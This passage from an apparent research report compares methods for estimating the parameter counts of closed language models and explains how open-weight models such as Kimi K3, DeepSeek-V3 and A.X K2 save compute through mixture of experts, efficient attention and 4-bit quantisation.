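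| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 68.2% | 584 billion | 183 billion–1.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

These are estimates of total parameters, because mixture-of-experts models store facts across all their sub-networks. Among the 41 open-weight models of this type, total parameters account for 67 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 41 percent for active parameters.

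On the same line, the scores Li reports for GPT-4 (68.6 percent) and GPT-4o (65.4 percent) correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters. These estimates also make GPT-4o smaller than GPT-4, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of the eight or nine that Erdil estimated. The bands around both estimates include Erdil's figures. The higher estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also fit Erdil's forecast that models would grow again, although several releases between those two scored lower than GPT-5.

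### Problems with the recall estimates

The method clearly fails for Claude Opus 4.8. With reasoning switched off, Li's estimates for the Claude Opus models are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the drop to refusals rather than to smaller models. The newer versions more often decline to answer when they are unsure, and a refusal earns no more points than a wrong answer.

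Refusals can greatly lower a model's estimated size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent of the fifth-tier questions and scored 72.6 percent overall, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of them and scored 51.1 percent overall, which corresponds to about 49 billion. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

Taking points away for wrong answers reduces this problem, but it also changes some estimates a lot. With a two-point penalty for each wrong answer, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses instead of declining to answer, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. Both scoring rules fit the open-weight models about equally well, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one.

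The first version of Li's paper deducted points for wrong answers and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) reproduced the analysis and found two serious problems. The first was that Li's program raised every negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess often and should have scored below zero on the hard tiers, so the error made them look better and flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, the same gain in score corresponds to a larger increase in size, so the estimates for the best models came out too high.

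The other problem was faulty questions. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, often because several researchers shared a name. After they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They took the large change as evidence that the method depends too much on scoring choices, and did not present the new estimate as reliable.

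They also tested both versions on models of known size. For Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, Li's original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 680 billion. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, the estimates were 589 billion and 564 billion. The corrections therefore changed the estimate much more for the larger model, where size is hardest to estimate.

Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. His revised paper, the source of the estimates in the table, leaves out 89 faulty questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. It also shows how the estimates change under other scoring rules. Under the rules that fit the open-weight models with an R² above 0.9, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 2.2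 to 4.9 trillion parameters.

The estimates above 1 trillion parameters rest on little data. Only two calibration points are above roughly that size, and the larger, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. The line puts V4 Pro at about a tenth of its true size with reasoning switched off, but turning reasoning on raises its score by 17 points, enough to increase the estimate about twelvefold. Kimi K3 would be a useful test because, at 2.8 trillion parameters, it is larger than any model in the calibration set. If the line holds at that size, Kimi K3 should score about 79 percent.

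Li left the Gemini 3 models out of the table because Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had helped determine the tiers. A question entered the sixth tier only if Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it correctly, so the model was bound to do well there. It scored 94 percent on that tier, against 67 percent for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated size would be 7.3 trillion parameters based on the line, and more than 30 trillion under some of the other scoring rules. Related Gemini 3 models also benefit, probably because they recall many of the same facts.

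The bands may be too narrow for closed models. Li excluded open-weight models from the calibration if they refused unusually often or if later training had damaged their recall. Closed models can have the same problems, but nobody can identify which ones do without knowing their true size. Training on more academic papers could also make a model look larger, because questions about computer scientists make up 43 percent of the three hardest tiers.

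The documentation for Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026) lists a newer estimator, which gives a range to account for refusals, and notes on how easily a developer could manipulate the estimate. A sample run in the documentation puts GPT-4.1 at 400 billion parameters, with a score of 63.9 percent, while the paper puts it at 2.2 trillion, with a score of 77.2 percent.

### Memorised popular texts

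Nikolić's method uses texts that almost every developer trains on, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, rather than obscure facts. Larger models memorise such texts more accurately. The method gives a lower bound on a model's size instead of a direct estimate.

Nikolić took passages from 37 popular texts and asked each model for the next word. The passages had six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and he took them from 100 random positions per length in each text. He tried five prompts for each passage and counted the answer as correct if any of them produced the right word. He repeated the test on four recent, little-known texts to measure how well each model predicts words it has not memorised. This came to 123,000 prompts per model.

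This gives 444 accuracy figures per model: one for each text and length, and another after subtracting the accuracy on the little-known texts. A statistical technique called principal component analysis combines them into a single number, z, that separates the models as clearly as possible. Nikolić fitted z to the sizes of 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

size in billions ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

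When he left out one model at a time, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. He therefore takes half the estimated size as a lower bound.

He also compares each closed model directly with dense models of known size, averaging the difference in accuracy for each text. He then tests statistically whether the closed model's lead across the 37 texts is larger than chance would explain. If it is, he takes the known model's size as a lower bound for the closed one. Among the dense models, about nine in ten such results were correct. The final bound is the higher of the two methods' results.

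Nikolić then tested 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models. All 16 bounds were below the true sizes, some far below. For WizardLM-2, the bound was 151 billion parameters, 86 percent of the true total. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, it was 111 billion, only 11 percent of the true total.

The closed models gave these results:

| Model | Lower bound on total parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
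| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion |

Several models have identical bounds because the direct comparison can only return the size of a known model. It cannot give a bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense models in the study.

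Nikolić suggests that OpenAI kept its models at about the same size from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and improved them in other ways, while Anthropic and Google built larger ones. The bounds are too loose to support this. In his test, the open-weight models MiMo-V2-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick have the same bound of 111 billion parameters, but their true sizes are 1 trillion and 400 billion. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 could differ in size just as much.

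The method also assumes that all models saw the popular texts about equally often in training. As evidence, Nikolić shows that models largely agree on which texts are easiest to predict. The average rank correlation between two models is 0.91 for popular texts and 0.43 for little-known ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. But if a developer repeated all the popular texts twice as often, its model would probably rank them in the same order and predict them more accurately. The model would then look larger than it is, and the lower bound could be wrong. Filtering out famous texts or training a model not to recite them would make it look smaller, which would only loosen the bound.

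### Comparing the estimates

Some models appear in more than one study. The recall figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in this table come from putting Li's reported scores into his formula.

| Model | Speed and price (Erdil) | Recall of facts (Li) | Memorised texts (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100–400 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion | at least 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.7–6.9 trillion | at least 111 billion |
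| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.3–3.4 trillion | at least 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5–5.1 trillion | at least 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 15–157 billion | at least 405 billion |

For GPT-4o, all three methods are compatible with a size of 120 to 400 billion parameters. For Claude Sonnet 4, the results conflict. The text-based bound is more than twice the top of the recall band, probably because of refusals. Nikolić's prompts ask for a best guess or the next word, so a cautious model has less reason to refuse.

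There is less evidence for the largest models. The size estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 depend on factual recall alone, because Nikolić did not test either model. Both most plausibly have one to several trillion parameters. The estimated range for GPT-5.5, 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, includes Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 is larger than the largest open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon came out after these studies.

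Even an exact total parameter count would leave the number of active parameters, and therefore the compute, unknown. If GPT-5.5 used the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5 percent, Li's range would imply 80 to 830 billion active parameters. Its training compute would be uncertain by a factor of ten even if OpenAI published the number of training tokens, and allowing for other shares would widen the range further.

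## How do open-weight designs do more with less compute?

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates each token to the earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts hold most of the parameters, while attention accounts for most of the extra compute that long texts require. Open-weight developers have redesigned both parts and published the details.

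### Mixture of experts

Where a dense model has one large feed-forward network in each layer, a mixture-of-experts model has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the steps as follows:

1. The router calculates a score for each expert from x, the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer.
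2. It keeps the K experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of expert m is e^(score of m) divided by the sum of e^(score) over the K chosen experts.
4. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

For example, if K is 2 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, so nobody decides in advance what each expert handles.

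Many models also have one or two shared experts, which process every token without routing. He et al. argue that shared experts learn the patterns common to all text, so the other experts, called routed experts, don't each have to learn them.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, gives enough detail to count the model's parameters. The model has 60 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 256 routed experts and one shared expert. Each expert consists of three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, or 44 million parameters in total.

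- All experts: 44 million × 257 × 60 ≈ 679 billion parameters
- Experts used for one token (8 routed, 1 shared): 44 million × 9 × 60 ≈ 24 billion parameters

The model's other 9 billion parameters, mainly for attention and vocabulary, are used for every token. Adding them gives the published totals of 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active.

A.X K2 therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 33 billion parameters but needs enough memory to hold 688 billion. Kimi K3, a larger model, has seven times as many parameters as Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B but does about a quarter of the arithmetic per token. Its parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the updated K3.1 Pro.

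### Keeping the experts busy

Routers tend to favour a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router picks it even more often, and the others take up memory without learning much. Uneven use also wastes time, because developers spread the experts over many processors, and the other processors have to wait for the busiest one.

The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven use of experts to the training loss, but this penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but leaves out when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones by a fixed amount.

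Biases adjusted in fixed steps lag behind when the pattern of use changes quickly. In Kimi K3, Moonshot replaced the fixed steps with Quantile Balancing, which is summarised in arxiviq's *Kimi K3*. K3 has 896 routed experts and uses 16 per token, so each expert should receive about 1.8 percent of the tokens. The method measures how far each expert's scores across the whole batch lie above or below the cutoff for being chosen, then sets the expert's bias so that about 1.8 percent of the tokens clear the cutoff.

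### How much compute the design saves

Sparsity is the total number of routed experts divided by the number used per token. It is 32 for DeepSeek-V3, 48 for Kimi K2 and 56 for Kimi K3. Before training Kimi K2, Moonshot trained small models with different sparsities but the same number of active parameters (*Kimi K2*, 2025). To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with sparsities of 8, 16 and 32 needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as much compute as a model with a sparsity of 48.

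By these figures, each doubling of sparsity from 8 to 32 saved 17 or 18 percent of the training compute but nearly doubled the memory for the experts. Going from 8 to 48 saves 41 percent of the compute and takes about six times the expert memory. Moonshot stopped at 48 because higher sparsity makes the model harder to train and serve.

The saving is larger compared with dense models. SK Telecom used scaling laws to help choose the design of A.X K2. The laws came from Tian and colleagues at Ant Group, who trained over 300 models in 2025. In their largest comparison, a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion after training on the same trillion tokens. The dense model took more than seven times as much training compute. Both models are far smaller than a frontier model, so the factor could differ at that scale.

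In theory, adding experts also has diminishing returns. An analysis by He and colleagues covers a simplified layer in which each expert always gives the same output. If nothing else changes, their upper bound on the error is roughly proportional to 1/M^(1/d), where M is the number of experts and d is the number of input dimensions. Halving this bound takes about four times as many experts with two dimensions and about a thousand times as many with ten. Real experts are networks whose outputs vary with the input, so the formula does not give a usable limit for them.

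Serving also gets harder as sparsity rises. If tokens picked K3's experts at random, a batch of 256 tokens would use 99 percent of the routed experts in each layer, but each expert would receive fewer than five tokens on average, so the processors would do very little work with each part of the model they read. A batch of 8,192 tokens would give each expert about 146. Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more processors with fast connections between them in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). A sparse model therefore suits a large service much better than a single user with one machine.

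### Smaller experts and Kimi K3's active parameters

Kimi K3 also uses LatentMoE, a design that Nvidia uses in Nemotron 3 Ultra. The layer shortens the list of numbers that represents a token before the routed experts process it, then expands the result to the original length. Halving the length also halves the size of each expert and the data sent between processors (jianyuh, 2026). The developer can then have twice as many experts and use twice as many per token with about the same compute.

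K3 compresses 7,168 numbers to 3,584, so a routed expert has 33 million parameters instead of 66 million. Choosing 16 of 896 experts instead of 8 of 448 raises the number of possible combinations in a layer from about 4 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10³³. More combinations let the model adapt its processing more closely to each token, but the count doesn't measure how much the model improves.

Sources disagree on whether K3 has about 50 billion or 104 billion active parameters. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot had not disclosed the number at launch, and the lower figure probably dates from then. Multiplying K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters by 16/896, the fraction of routed experts active for each token, gives exactly 50 billion, but this leaves out most of the parameters that process every token. The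 dimensions in the model card imply that the 16 routed experts account for about 49 billion active parameters, the two shared experts for 12 billion, and attention and the remaining parts for the other 43 billion.

Moonshot claims K3 improves scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times over K2, so the same training compute produces a better model. This figure is Moonshot's own measurement, and it includes gains from better data and training recipes as well as the new architecture. It doesn't mean K3 takes less compute to run than K2, since K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters.

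The table lists K3 with other recent open-weight models, including *K2-Horizon* (2026) and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts used per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | – | – |
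| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 8 of 384, plus 1 shared | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 28.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 8.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | 14.8 trillion |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | – | – |

All of these models use between 3 and 6 percent of their parameters for each token. By the usual formula, A.X K2's training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half as much as DeepSeek-V3's. The difference comes almost entirely from training on fewer tokens. SK Telecom had 16.2 trillion candidate tokens and selected about half of them for quality and difficulty, because its budget was too small to train on them all.

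### The key-value cache

Mixture of experts does not reduce the compute or memory that attention needs. When a model generates a token, each attention layer compares that token's query, a list of numbers, with each earlier token's key, another list. The closer the match, the more of the earlier token's value, a third list, the layer adds to its output. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them for each new token.

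Its size is

layers × numbers stored per token and layer × bytes per number × tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. In each one it stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers in total. At two bytes per number and the full context of 131,072 tokens (128K), the cache takes up

126 × 2,048 × 2 × 131,072 ≈ 68 billion bytes, or 68 GB.

Llama's key-value cache is already smaller because attention heads share keys and values. Each layer has 128 heads, which make separate comparisons, and each group of 16 heads shares one key and one value. If each head had its own, the cache would take up 1.1 terabytes.

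DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. Each layer compresses the keys and values of all heads into one list of 512 numbers and stores 64 more for the token's position. It recovers the information for each head from this list when it needs it. With 61 layers, the cache takes up

61 × 576 × 2 × 131,072 ≈ 9.2 GB.

Every conversation needs its own cache. An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 GB of memory. Not counting the memory for the models, that is enough for the caches of two such conversations with Llama or fifteen with DeepSeek-V3. More conversations per processor allow larger batches, which sparse models need.

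A smaller cache doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Moonshot kept MLA for Kimi K2 but used 64 attention heads instead of DeepSeek-V3's 128. In its tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent, but it would have raised K2's inference compute by 83 percent at 128K tokens. SK Telecom also chose 64 heads for A.X K2, citing Moonshot's findings.

### Reading only part of the text

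Sparse attention saves compute by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest method is a sliding window, which covers only the most recent tokens. Arcee AI's Trinity Large uses a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). The fourth layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the model can still use information from outside the window.

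DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects tokens by relevance. A small network called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the attention layer then attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At 128K tokens, this is 1.6 percent of the text. The saving grows with the length of the text, and there is none below 2,048 tokens. The method does not shrink the cache, because any earlier token may become relevant later. The indexer must still score every earlier token, so its work grows with the length of the text.

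SK Telecom also used this method in A.X K2, which provides a check by another developer. The company first trained the model with full attention and then added the indexer. The model scored 62.80 on LongBench, a test of understanding long documents, before the indexer was added and 62.99 after. However, many LongBench documents are only several thousand words long, so the indexer can keep a large share of each one. The finished model also scored 94.6 on RULER, which tests retrieval from texts of up to 256K tokens. That is better evidence for long texts, though many RULER tasks involve finding planted facts, which is easier than following a long argument.

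Z.ai adopted both MLA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention in GLM-5, the first model in the series that includes GLM-5.2. It also reduced the layers from 92 in GLM-4.7 to 78. Raschka assumes this was to make the model faster, since a processor has to work through layers one after another.

DeepSeek V4 goes further in the same direction. It keeps nearby text in detail, stores distant text in a more compressed form, and retrieves only selected parts of that distant text. According to genaiassembling, DeepSeek aimed to reduce the cost of working with a million tokens.

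### Linear attention

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. In Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version, each attention head updates its table for every new token:

1. It multiplies the entries by factors between 0 and 1, so that older information fades.
2. It uses the token's key to look up the value the table currently holds for that key.
3. It replaces part of the old value with the token's own value.
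4. It uses the token's query to read the result from the table.

These steps take the same amount of work for the tenth token as for the millionth, but a fixed table can hold only so much information. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tiny model that had to retrieve exact items from earlier in a sequence. With a fixed store of 64 numbers, the model was wrong 99.4 percent of the time. With a single layer of full attention added, it made no errors. The second model had more memory, so the result shows what full attention adds but not which design is better given the same resources.

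Developers therefore combine the two kinds of layers. Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers that use MLA, and nearly every full-attention layer follows three KDA layers. Moonshot chose this three-to-one ratio after testing several ratios on Kimi Linear, an earlier model with 48 billion parameters. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Inside Kimi Linear* reports that this model generates text about six times as fast as it would with full attention in every layer, a gain Moonshot measured at a context of one million tokens.

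A rough calculation for K3 shows how much context length matters. Each layer has 96 attention heads. If each head's keys and values have 128 numbers, comparing a token with one earlier token and adding its value takes 4 × 96 × 128, or about 49,000, operations in one layer. The table compares this work with the 208 billion operations per token given by the usual rule of two operations for each of the 104 billion active parameters. It leaves out KDA, which takes a small number of operations that doesn't grow with context length.

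| Earlier tokens | Full attention in all 93 layers | Full attention in 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 37 billion (18%) | 10 billion (5%) |
| 131,072 | 599 billion (288%) | 155 billion (74%) |
| 1,048,576 | 4.8 trillion (2,300%) | 1.2 trillion (590%) |

The hybrid design saves little on short questions. At a million tokens, it removes nearly three quarters of the attention computation, but the 24 remaining attention layers still need about six times as much computation as the rest of the model. The cache also shrinks by about three quarters, since only these 24 layers need one.

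Moonshot released the parameters of K3.1 Pro in November 2026, having replaced full attention in these 24 layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that each token now attends to at most 2,048 earlier ones in these layers. By the same calculation, the attention work at a million tokens falls to about 2.4 billion operations, plus the indexer's work.

Ant Group used a simpler kind of linear attention in its trillion-parameter Ling 2.5. The company reports 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32K tokens, according to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring*. The developers measured both this gain and Kimi Linear's themselves. The gains also depend on hardware, batch size and software quality, so other services may see smaller ones.

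### Optimisers and stable training

Developers can also save training compute by changing the optimiser, the procedure that sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters at once and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns in the data don't dominate it.

In early 2025, Moonshot estimated that the Muon optimiser needed about 52 percent of the training compute that AdamW, another optimiser, needed to reach the same loss. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford later tuned both kinds of optimiser with equal care and found a much smaller gain. Methods like Muon trained models with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but the speedup fell to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Part of Moonshot's gain may therefore have come from a poorly tuned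 AdamW, and it is unclear how much remains for a model with a trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* reports Moonshot's claim that MuonClip, the version of Muon it used for Kimi K2, "substantially outperforms" AdamW, but gives no figure.

MuonClip also keeps attention scores from growing too large, which can make the loss spike. After a spike, a developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the training. Moonshot reports that K2 had no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with AdamW and had no spikes that forced it to return to a checkpoint, so stable training doesn't require Muon.

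Some changes improve stability or quality but require more compute. SK Telecom added a step to A.X K2 that dampens extreme values inside the model. The step slowed training by about 5 percent but kept the run stable and made it easier to store the model's numbers with fewer bits. In K3, Moonshot let each layer draw on the outputs of much earlier layers. Raschka reports that this added about 4 percent overhead in training and 2 percent in running the model, and brought a small but consistent improvement.

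### What closed developers use

Closed developers use some of the same methods. Google has described Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 as mixture-of-experts models, and its researchers published much of the early work on the design, including GShard and Switch Transformer. OpenAI has not confirmed the design of its leading models, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token and limits attention in half of its layers to a short sliding window. So by then OpenAI knew how to build a very sparse model with attention that takes less compute. Anthropic has not published Claude's architecture.

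Published methods spread quickly among open-weight developers. DeepSeek released DeepSeek Sparse Attention in September 2025, Z.ai used it in GLM-5 less than five months later, and Moonshot was using it in K3.1 Pro by November 2026. Z.ai also adopted Moonshot's KDA. The website version of Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes GLM-5.3-Flash as combining KDA with MLA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can add a new kind of attention to an existing model without repeating all of its pre-training.

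Closed developers can read open-weight developers' reports and test the methods on their own models. An open-weight developer that publishes a better design therefore probably leads for only a few months, and only over rivals that had not already found something similar. Closed developers can also keep their own improvements secret and combine them with the published methods.

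## How much does lower numerical precision save?

Developers can also save memory and processor time by using fewer bits for each of a model's numbers. Storing a parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory it needs by nearly three quarters. Savings in training are smaller and harder to get, because rounding errors can make training unstable.

### How 4-bit numbers work

BF16, the usual 16-bit format, has 1 bit for a number's sign, 8 for its exponent (the power of two that sets its rough size) and 7 for its digits. The 4-bit format has 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 digit bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

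Most parameters are much closer to zero than 0.5 is, so 4-bit formats group numbers into blocks and store a scale for each block. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.9. Dividing it by a scale of 0.15 gives 6, the highest value available. A parameter of 0.4 becomes 2.67, which rounds to 3, so the processor later reads it as 0.45. A parameter of 0.03 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One unusually large number, or outlier, can make the rounding coarser for the whole block. If the largest number were 9, the scale would be 1.5, and everything below 0.375 would round to zero.

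In the MXFP4 format, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. Nvidia's NVFP4 has an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each takes 4.5 bits, and *QATFactory* (2026) gives the same figure. MXFP4's scales must be powers of two, so in the example the scale would be 0.25 instead of 0.15, and the processor would read 0.9 as 1.0. NVFP4 allows finer scales, and because its blocks are smaller, an outlier affects fewer numbers.

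### Quantising after or during training

Post-training quantisation rounds the parameters of a finished model. It needs little or no further training, but the model can't adapt to the rounding errors.

In quantisation-aware training, the program rounds the parameters each time the model processes text but applies updates to a more precise copy, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. Rounding only the parameters doesn't reduce the processor time needed for training, because the multiplications still run at high precision.

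Low-precision training also rounds the activations, the values that pass between layers, so processors can multiply 8-bit or 4-bit numbers directly. This makes training itself faster.

Moonshot AI used quantisation-aware training for Kimi K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, with the 4-bit MXFP4 format for weights and an 8-bit format for activations, so K3's 4-bit weights are not evidence that Moonshot pre-trained the model in 4 bits.

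### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

At 4.25 bits each, K3's parameters would take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.49 TB,

compared with 5.6 TB at 16 bits. The released file is slightly larger, at about 1.56 TB according to the cloud company Lambda.

The difference arises because Moonshot did not quantise the whole model. Nvidia (2026), which published a converted version of K3, states that the original has MXFP4 routed experts but 16-bit attention. The dimensions on Moonshot's model card imply about 2.72 trillion parameters in the routed experts and 55 billion elsewhere. If all of the other parameters use 16 bits, the sum is:

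- Routed experts: 2.72 trillion × 4.25 bits ≈ 1.45 TB
- Everything else: 55 billion × 16 bits ≈ 0.11 TB

The total matches the released file.

The 16-bit part matters more when K3 writes for a single user. For each token, the processors read about 49 billion routed parameters, which take up 26 GB, and the 55 billion 16-bit parameters, which take up 110 GB. The total of 136 GB is only a third less than the 208 GB they would read if all these parameters were stored at 16 bits. A busy service uses nearly all the experts at every step, so it gets almost the full saving of 72 percent.

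A server with eight H200 processors has 1,128 GB of memory, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. K3 therefore needs two such servers, and at 16 bits its parameters alone would fill five. For newer hardware, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X processors. K3 barely fits on a single B300 server and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory.

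Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, is much easier to run at 4 bits than at 8. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest setup for the 4-bit version with a 256K-token context. At 8 bits, the parameters would take up about 1 TB, leaving little room on those GPUs for the key-value cache.

A model that fits in memory can still be slow. A user reported on Moonshot AI's K3 page that they ran the model on 16 H200s. The parameters took up 103 GB of each processor's 141 GB of memory, and the cache had room for about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of K3's maximum context. The model generated 16.8 tokens per second for one request and about 147 in total for 54 requests. On 16 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, vLLM reached 118 tokens per second for one request, or 370 with a small model drafting tokens ahead. H200s can't multiply 4-bit numbers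 directly, so they first convert the weights to 16 bits. GB300s are also faster in other ways, so the number format explains only part of the gap.

### What quantised models lose

How much a model loses depends partly on how long its developer trained it. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. When they quantised finished 16-bit models, the loss rose by about

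C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and P is the number of bits per weight after quantisation. The other letters are fitted constants.

The exponents a and b are similar, so the damage from quantisation depends mainly on the ratio of tokens to parameters and is greater in overtrained models. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. At low enough precision, further training made the quantised model worse. A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run therefore can't simply add the savings from overtraining to those from quantisation. Models that Kumar's team had trained at lower precision lost less when quantised.

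Large mixture-of-experts models seem to lose little performance on standard tests at 4-bit precision. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) compared NVFP4 versions of three models with the originals on six tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic.

| Model | Original format | Original average | NVFP4 average | MMLU | GSM8K |
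|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | 4-bit experts | 82.4 | 81.9 | 89.5 → 89.2 | 94.4 → 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 16-bit | 80.3 | 79.0 | 89.5 → 89.5 | 85.1 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 16-bit | 73.3 | 72.4 | 79.3 → 78.0 | 89.5 → 88.3 |

Kimi K2.5 kept 99.4 percent of its average score, but its experts already had 4-bit weights, so the result mostly shows that rounding the activations as well does little harm. Qwen3.5 is the better test of going from 16 bits to 4. It lost nothing on the exam questions of MMLU but six points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. An error in one step of a calculation can make later steps wrong, which may be why the GSM8K score fell more. However, the smaller Qwen3 lost about the same on both tests.

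Lee and colleagues tested a version of Kimi K2.5 in NVFP4 with half of its expert weights set to zero. It kept 96 percent of the original's score on the six general tests but only 91 percent on three reasoning tests. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, its accuracy fell from 95.7 to 84.7 percent. With a cruder compression method, 88 percent of the AIME answers reached the limit of 65,536 tokens before finishing, so a compressed model can lose some of its savings by writing longer answers. These losses come from quantisation and the removed weights together, so 4-bit rounding alone probably does less harm.

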